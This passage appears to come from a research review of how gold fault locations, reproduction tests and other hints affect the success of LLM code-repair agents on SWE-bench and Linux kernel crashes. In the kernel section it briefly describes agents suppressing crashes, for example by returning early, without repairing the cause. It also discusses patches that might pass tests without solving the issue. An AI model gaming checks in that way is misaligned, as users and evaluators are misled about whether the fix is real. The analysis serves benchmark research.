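| Agentless | 35.7% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| KGCompass | 17.0% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| ExpeRepair | 40.3% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

In the shared stage, Agentless's gain from the gold lines fell from 12.3 points to 1.3, but presenting the same lines differently added another 14 points. KGCompass's gain rose from 13.7 points to 33.3, partly because it performed so poorly in that stage with its own locations. The measured benefit of a correct location therefore applies only to the prompt format used to measure it.

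More attempts resolved more tasks, but many remained unresolved. In their original pipelines, the systems each wrote ten patches per task from the gold lines. If they had always chosen the best of the ten, they would have resolved 49% to 56% of the tasks. For 101 of the 300 tasks, none of the 30 patches from the three systems worked. Agentless's logs for these tasks most often showed wrong API calls or runtime errors, incomplete fixes, and missing imports.

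### File hints for an agent that can search

An agent can search for the relevant code on its own, so a location hint may help it less than it would help a system that can't search. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested three repair models in a scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent. Each model attempted the 500 Verified tasks four times: once without a hint, once with files predicted by each of two small localizers, and once with the gold files. The prompt presented the files as likely starting points, and the agent could still read and edit others.

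| Repair model | No hint | Files from Qwen4B | Files from Gemma4E4B | Gold files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 43.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| All three | 44.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |

The predicted files produced more than half the gain that the gold files did, although the localizers ranked a gold file first on only 61% to 65% of tasks. The average gains of 4.3 and 4.5 points are close to the 4.39 points Tamoyan and colleagues measured with SHERLOC's findings.

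A more accurate localizer didn't always lead to better repair. Gemma4E4B was slightly more accurate than Qwen4B, but Gemma4-26B resolved 13 more tasks when given the files Qwen4B picked than when given Gemma4E4B's. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The gold files also shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes. Runs had a limit of 30 minutes, so part of the gain may have come from agents finishing in time.

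### How much of the change is chance

Across the three models, there were 1,500 pairs of runs. The agent succeeded only with the gold files in 230 pairs and only without them in 114. An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed, so many of these differences are probably noise. Al Awad and Ivanov ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure the noise directly.

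Chance alone could explain the 114 losses if the agent's results varied enough between runs. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving a certain task, with or without the hint. In a quarter of the paired runs on that task, the run without the hint will succeed and the run with it will fail. If 30% of the tasks were like this and the results on the others never varied, chance would produce about 113 losses.

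That much variation is plausible. When Agentless wrote ten patches per task from the same gold lines, Zhao and colleagues found that at least one patch worked for 153 tasks, but all ten worked for only 63. Results were mixed on the other 90 of the 300 tasks, also 30%. Most of these tasks probably didn't have an even chance of success on each attempt, so this noise might explain most, but not all, of the 114 losses.

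Chance produces about as many improvements as losses, so it should largely cancel out of the net result. If all 114 losses were noise, about 114 of the improvements would be too, leaving 116 that make up the net gain of 7.7 points. Al Awad and Ivanov give a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 10.1 points. This is probably a little too narrow because the same 500 tasks appear three times, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Researchers would have to repeat the runs to find out whether the hints did real harm on some tasks.

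### Location compared with a reproduction test

An agent that knows where to edit may still not know what the code should do. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared the gold location with four other kinds of information, which they call signals. They took each one from the gold patch or the hidden tests and gave it to SWE-agent:

- The edit location is their name for the gold location, given as files, functions and line ranges.
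- The reproduction test consists of the hidden fail-to-pass tests, with their code and the command that runs them.
- The regression tests are the existing tests that must still pass, with their command.
- The execution context is the chain of function calls around the fault, with the code near each call.
- The API usage lists the function calls that the gold patch adds or changes, with their arguments and definitions.

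The experiment covered 1,243 tasks from Verified, SWE-bench Live and the Python and Go parts of Pro. The table shows resolve rates by type of task.

| Signal supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
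| Reproduction test | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

On bug fixes, the reproduction test raised the resolve rate by 44.1 points, compared with 13.9 for the edit location. The edit location also ranked below execution context and API usage on Live and Pro, but above both on Verified. Li and colleagues suggest that API usage helped less on Verified because models already know functions from Django and other popular libraries.

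The other two signals also contain location information, so the lower rank of location on Live and Pro doesn't mean that it matters less. For 962 of the 1,243 tasks, the failing test produced no error trace that reached the source code. For these tasks, the trace signal instead lists the function calls leading to the gold edit location, which shows where to edit. The API usage signal names the file to edit, gives an approximate line and shows how to call the function.

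The instructions may also have reduced the benefit of the edit location. They required agents given the location to edit every listed place and nothing else, and told them not to run the repository's existing tests. The standard instructions for unaided agents included neither restriction.

The reproduction test has an advantage because the same tests decide whether a task counts as resolved, so an agent can keep editing until they pass. Li and colleagues read 50 patches themselves and used GPT-5 to check the rest, and found none that passed the tests without solving the issue. When they replaced the test code with a description of the required behaviour, the benefit fell by only 4%. Much of the test's value therefore seems to come from stating requirements that the issue left unclear.

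A reproduction test also helps with localization. Unaided agents read an average of 8.0 files per task, compared with 4.0 when they had the edit location and 4.4 when they had the test. Some of the gain from the test may therefore come from finding the code sooner.

Li and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds without gold information. They had a stronger model find each signal and a weaker model use it, on 100 tasks per benchmark. The table shows the gain over the weaker model alone, in percentage points.

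| Benchmark | Edit location found by an agent | Reproduction test written by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 12 | 26 |
| Live | 8 | 24 |
| Pro, Python | 6 | 28 |
| Pro, Go | 6 | 19 |

The reproduction test again helped most, even though only 20.5% of the agents' tests fully reproduced the issue, so an imperfect test is apparently still useful. The agents' locations included 74.9% of the gold files and 48.2% of the gold lines. Most of the gain in this experiment came from the stronger model's abilities, because signals the weaker model found for itself raised its resolve rate by at most 4 points.

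### Why the gains do not add up

For bug fixes, the gains from the five signals add up to 95 percentage points, which would raise the unaided rate of 23.2% to an impossible 118%. Agents given all five signals at once resolved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark tested. This is not very surprising, because the signals together specify where to edit, which functions to call and which tests to pass.

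When two signals supply the same information, the gain from providing both is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. On the Python tasks from Pro, GPT-5 resolved 31.7% with the execution context and 34.1% when it also had the edit location. The edit location added little because the execution context usually led the model there already.

The edit location was more useful alongside a reproduction test. GPT-5 resolved 80.0% of the same tasks with both, compared with 56.8% with the reproduction and regression tests. The agent can use the location to find where to work and the reproduction test to see what result to aim for, so neither is redundant.

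### Linux kernel crashes

A correct location can also change what kind of patch an agent writes. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 Linux kernel crashes that an automated tool had found by running unusual sequences of operations. They ran mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro on the crashes three times, with and without the names of the files that the developers had changed. In both settings, the agent could compile its patched kernel and check whether it still crashed.

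| Measure | Unaided | With gold files |
|---|---|---|
| Crash no longer occurs | 75.0% | 69.4% |
| Patch equivalent to the developers' | 15.3% | 17.2% |

When the agent was given the gold files, it stopped crashes less often but was slightly more likely to write the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the agent relied less on crash suppression, in which a patch avoids the crash without repairing its cause. For example, the patch may make a function return early, before it reaches the check that fails.

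The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A language model judged patches equivalent only if they had the same structure and logic as the developers' patch. A correct fix in another file could not count, so directing the agent to the gold files would tend to raise this measure even if it led to no more correct repairs. The increase is also only about ten crashes. Huang and colleagues say the true share of valid patches lies somewhere between the two measures, a range too wide to show whether the gold files led to more correct repairs.

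By contrast, test feedback from rerunning the crash raised the share of crashes stopped from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of equivalent patches only from 15.0% to 15.3%. This is a reason to be cautious about the reproduction test's large lead in the SWE-bench experiments, where success also depended mostly on passing the supplied tests. However, SWE-bench's tests usually check more than the absence of a crash, so patches that only suppress a crash are probably less of a problem there.

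### How much code to supply with the location

Sepidband and colleagues tested how much code a model needs besides the gold location, using the 500 Verified tasks. They gave GPT-5-mini 61 combinations of files, functions and lines. The model had no tools and attempted each task once with each combination.

The model resolved 18 tasks with only the issue text and 281 with the full text of the gold files. This gain is much larger than in the other studies, but without the files the model could not see any code. The result shows that a model must see code to repair it, but gives little evidence of how much a localizer would help an agent that can open files.

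Giving a more precise location within the gold files had a much smaller effect. Naming the gold functions raised the number of resolved tasks from 281 to 295, and adding the gold lines raised it to 299. Across all the settings, twelve pairs differed only in whether the prompt identified the gold lines, and the average was 298 resolved tasks both with and without them.

Additional files helped somewhat more. The last column of the table shows the average for each set of files across the 20 function and line settings used with it.

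| Files supplied | Average number of files | Average tokens | Average tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold files only | 1.25 | 12,000 | 291 |
| Gold files and files linked to them by imports | 18.1 | 96,000 | 295 |
| Gold files and files chosen by a language model | 8.5 | 58,000 | 305 |

The files a language model chose did better than the files linked by imports and took up less space. But the model chose them after seeing the gold locations, which a real system wouldn't have. The best setting resolved 317 tasks (63.4%), using files and functions chosen by a language model along with the gold lines. Because this was the highest of 61 results, each from one attempt per task, some of its lead is probably luck.

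Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence that relevant code helps, and that the benefit isn't just due to a longer prompt. They gave Agentless the gold lines and added KGCompass's material on the issue and related functions to the prompt. Assuming the best of ten patches was always chosen, the added material raised the resolve rate from 51.0% to 60.7%. Uninformative text of the same length left the rate at 51.0%, and material about a different issue in the same repository lowered it to 49.3%.

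Adding ExpeRepair's material to KGCompass's gave a rate of 60.0%, slightly lower than with KGCompass's alone. Replacing both with material about another issue reduced the rate to 21.0%, and the model often failed to produce any patch. A wrong hint stated confidently can therefore lower the rate more than a correct one raises it, at least in a workflow that can't check the hint by searching.

### What a gold location gives away

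A gold location can reveal part of the diagnosis. In django-15863, knowing that the fix belongs in the line that converts the number to text nearly explains why the digits are lost. In matplotlib-23476, naming `__getstate__` reveals that the fix should correct the saved resolution and leave the on-screen doubling unchanged, a choice the best agent got wrong.

A complete list of gold locations also shows how many places need to change, which an agent working from the issue has to discover for itself. In the Django task about time zones, such a list would have shown that the SQLite and Oracle code needed repair as well as the MySQL code.

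Some of the gain from oracle localization may therefore come from help with diagnosis, especially when researchers supply lines or functions. A localizer could match that gain only if it made the same diagnosis. It would also have to be right every time, because these experiments present the gold location as certain or highly likely. A file name reveals much less about the diagnosis, so Al Awad and Ivanov's results are a better guide to the value of finding the right file.

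On average, GPT-5-mini resolved no more tasks with the gold lines than with the gold files alone, so any leak of the diagnosis through the lines may not matter much in practice. Gold locations can also understate what localization could contribute, because they leave out support locations.

### Why the gains differ between studies

The gain from a correct location depends on how often the system would have missed it and how often it can make use of it:

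gain ≈ share of tasks where the system misses the location × share of those it can repair once told

Supplying the correct location helps more when a system often misses it. If a system can repair half of the tasks it mislocates once it has the correct location, it would gain 20 percentage points if it misses the location on 40% of tasks, but only 5 if it misses on 10%. In Zhao and colleagues' study, KGCompass had the gold file among its candidates least often (65.3% of tasks) and gained the most in its original pipeline, while ExpeRepair had it most often (85.3%) and gained the least.

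A weaker model tends to be worse at both finding and repairing faulty code, so model strength affects both parts of this calculation. This may be why the gains of Al Awad and Ivanov's three models don't consistently shrink as their unaided scores rise. GLM-4.7 had the lowest unaided score and gained the most (9.2 points), but Qwen3.5-35B had the highest and gained more than Gemma4-26B (7.4 points against 6.6).

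Strong models may gain little from being given the correct file names. The largest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' study failed at file localization on only 5.6% of Verified tasks, so a perfect list of files would be unlikely to raise its resolve rate by much more than 5.6 percentage points. None of the five oracle studies supplied locations to a leading model from 2026.

The wording of the hint may also matter. Al Awad and Ivanov's agents could ignore the suggested files, which limits the harm from a bad hint but lets an agent ignore a good one. Li and colleagues' agents had to edit exactly the places listed. This keeps them from editing irrelevant code, but it rules out a correct fix elsewhere. Neither study tested both wordings on the same tasks, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

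It is also uncertain whether agents would benefit more from being told the correct lines than the correct files. The agents in Li and colleagues' study found only about half of the gold lines, which suggests that they have more to gain from being told the lines. But GPT-5-mini did no better on average when it was given the gold lines in addition to the full gold files. Perhaps a model that has read the right file can usually work out where to edit, and an agent that reads only parts of a file may need more help.
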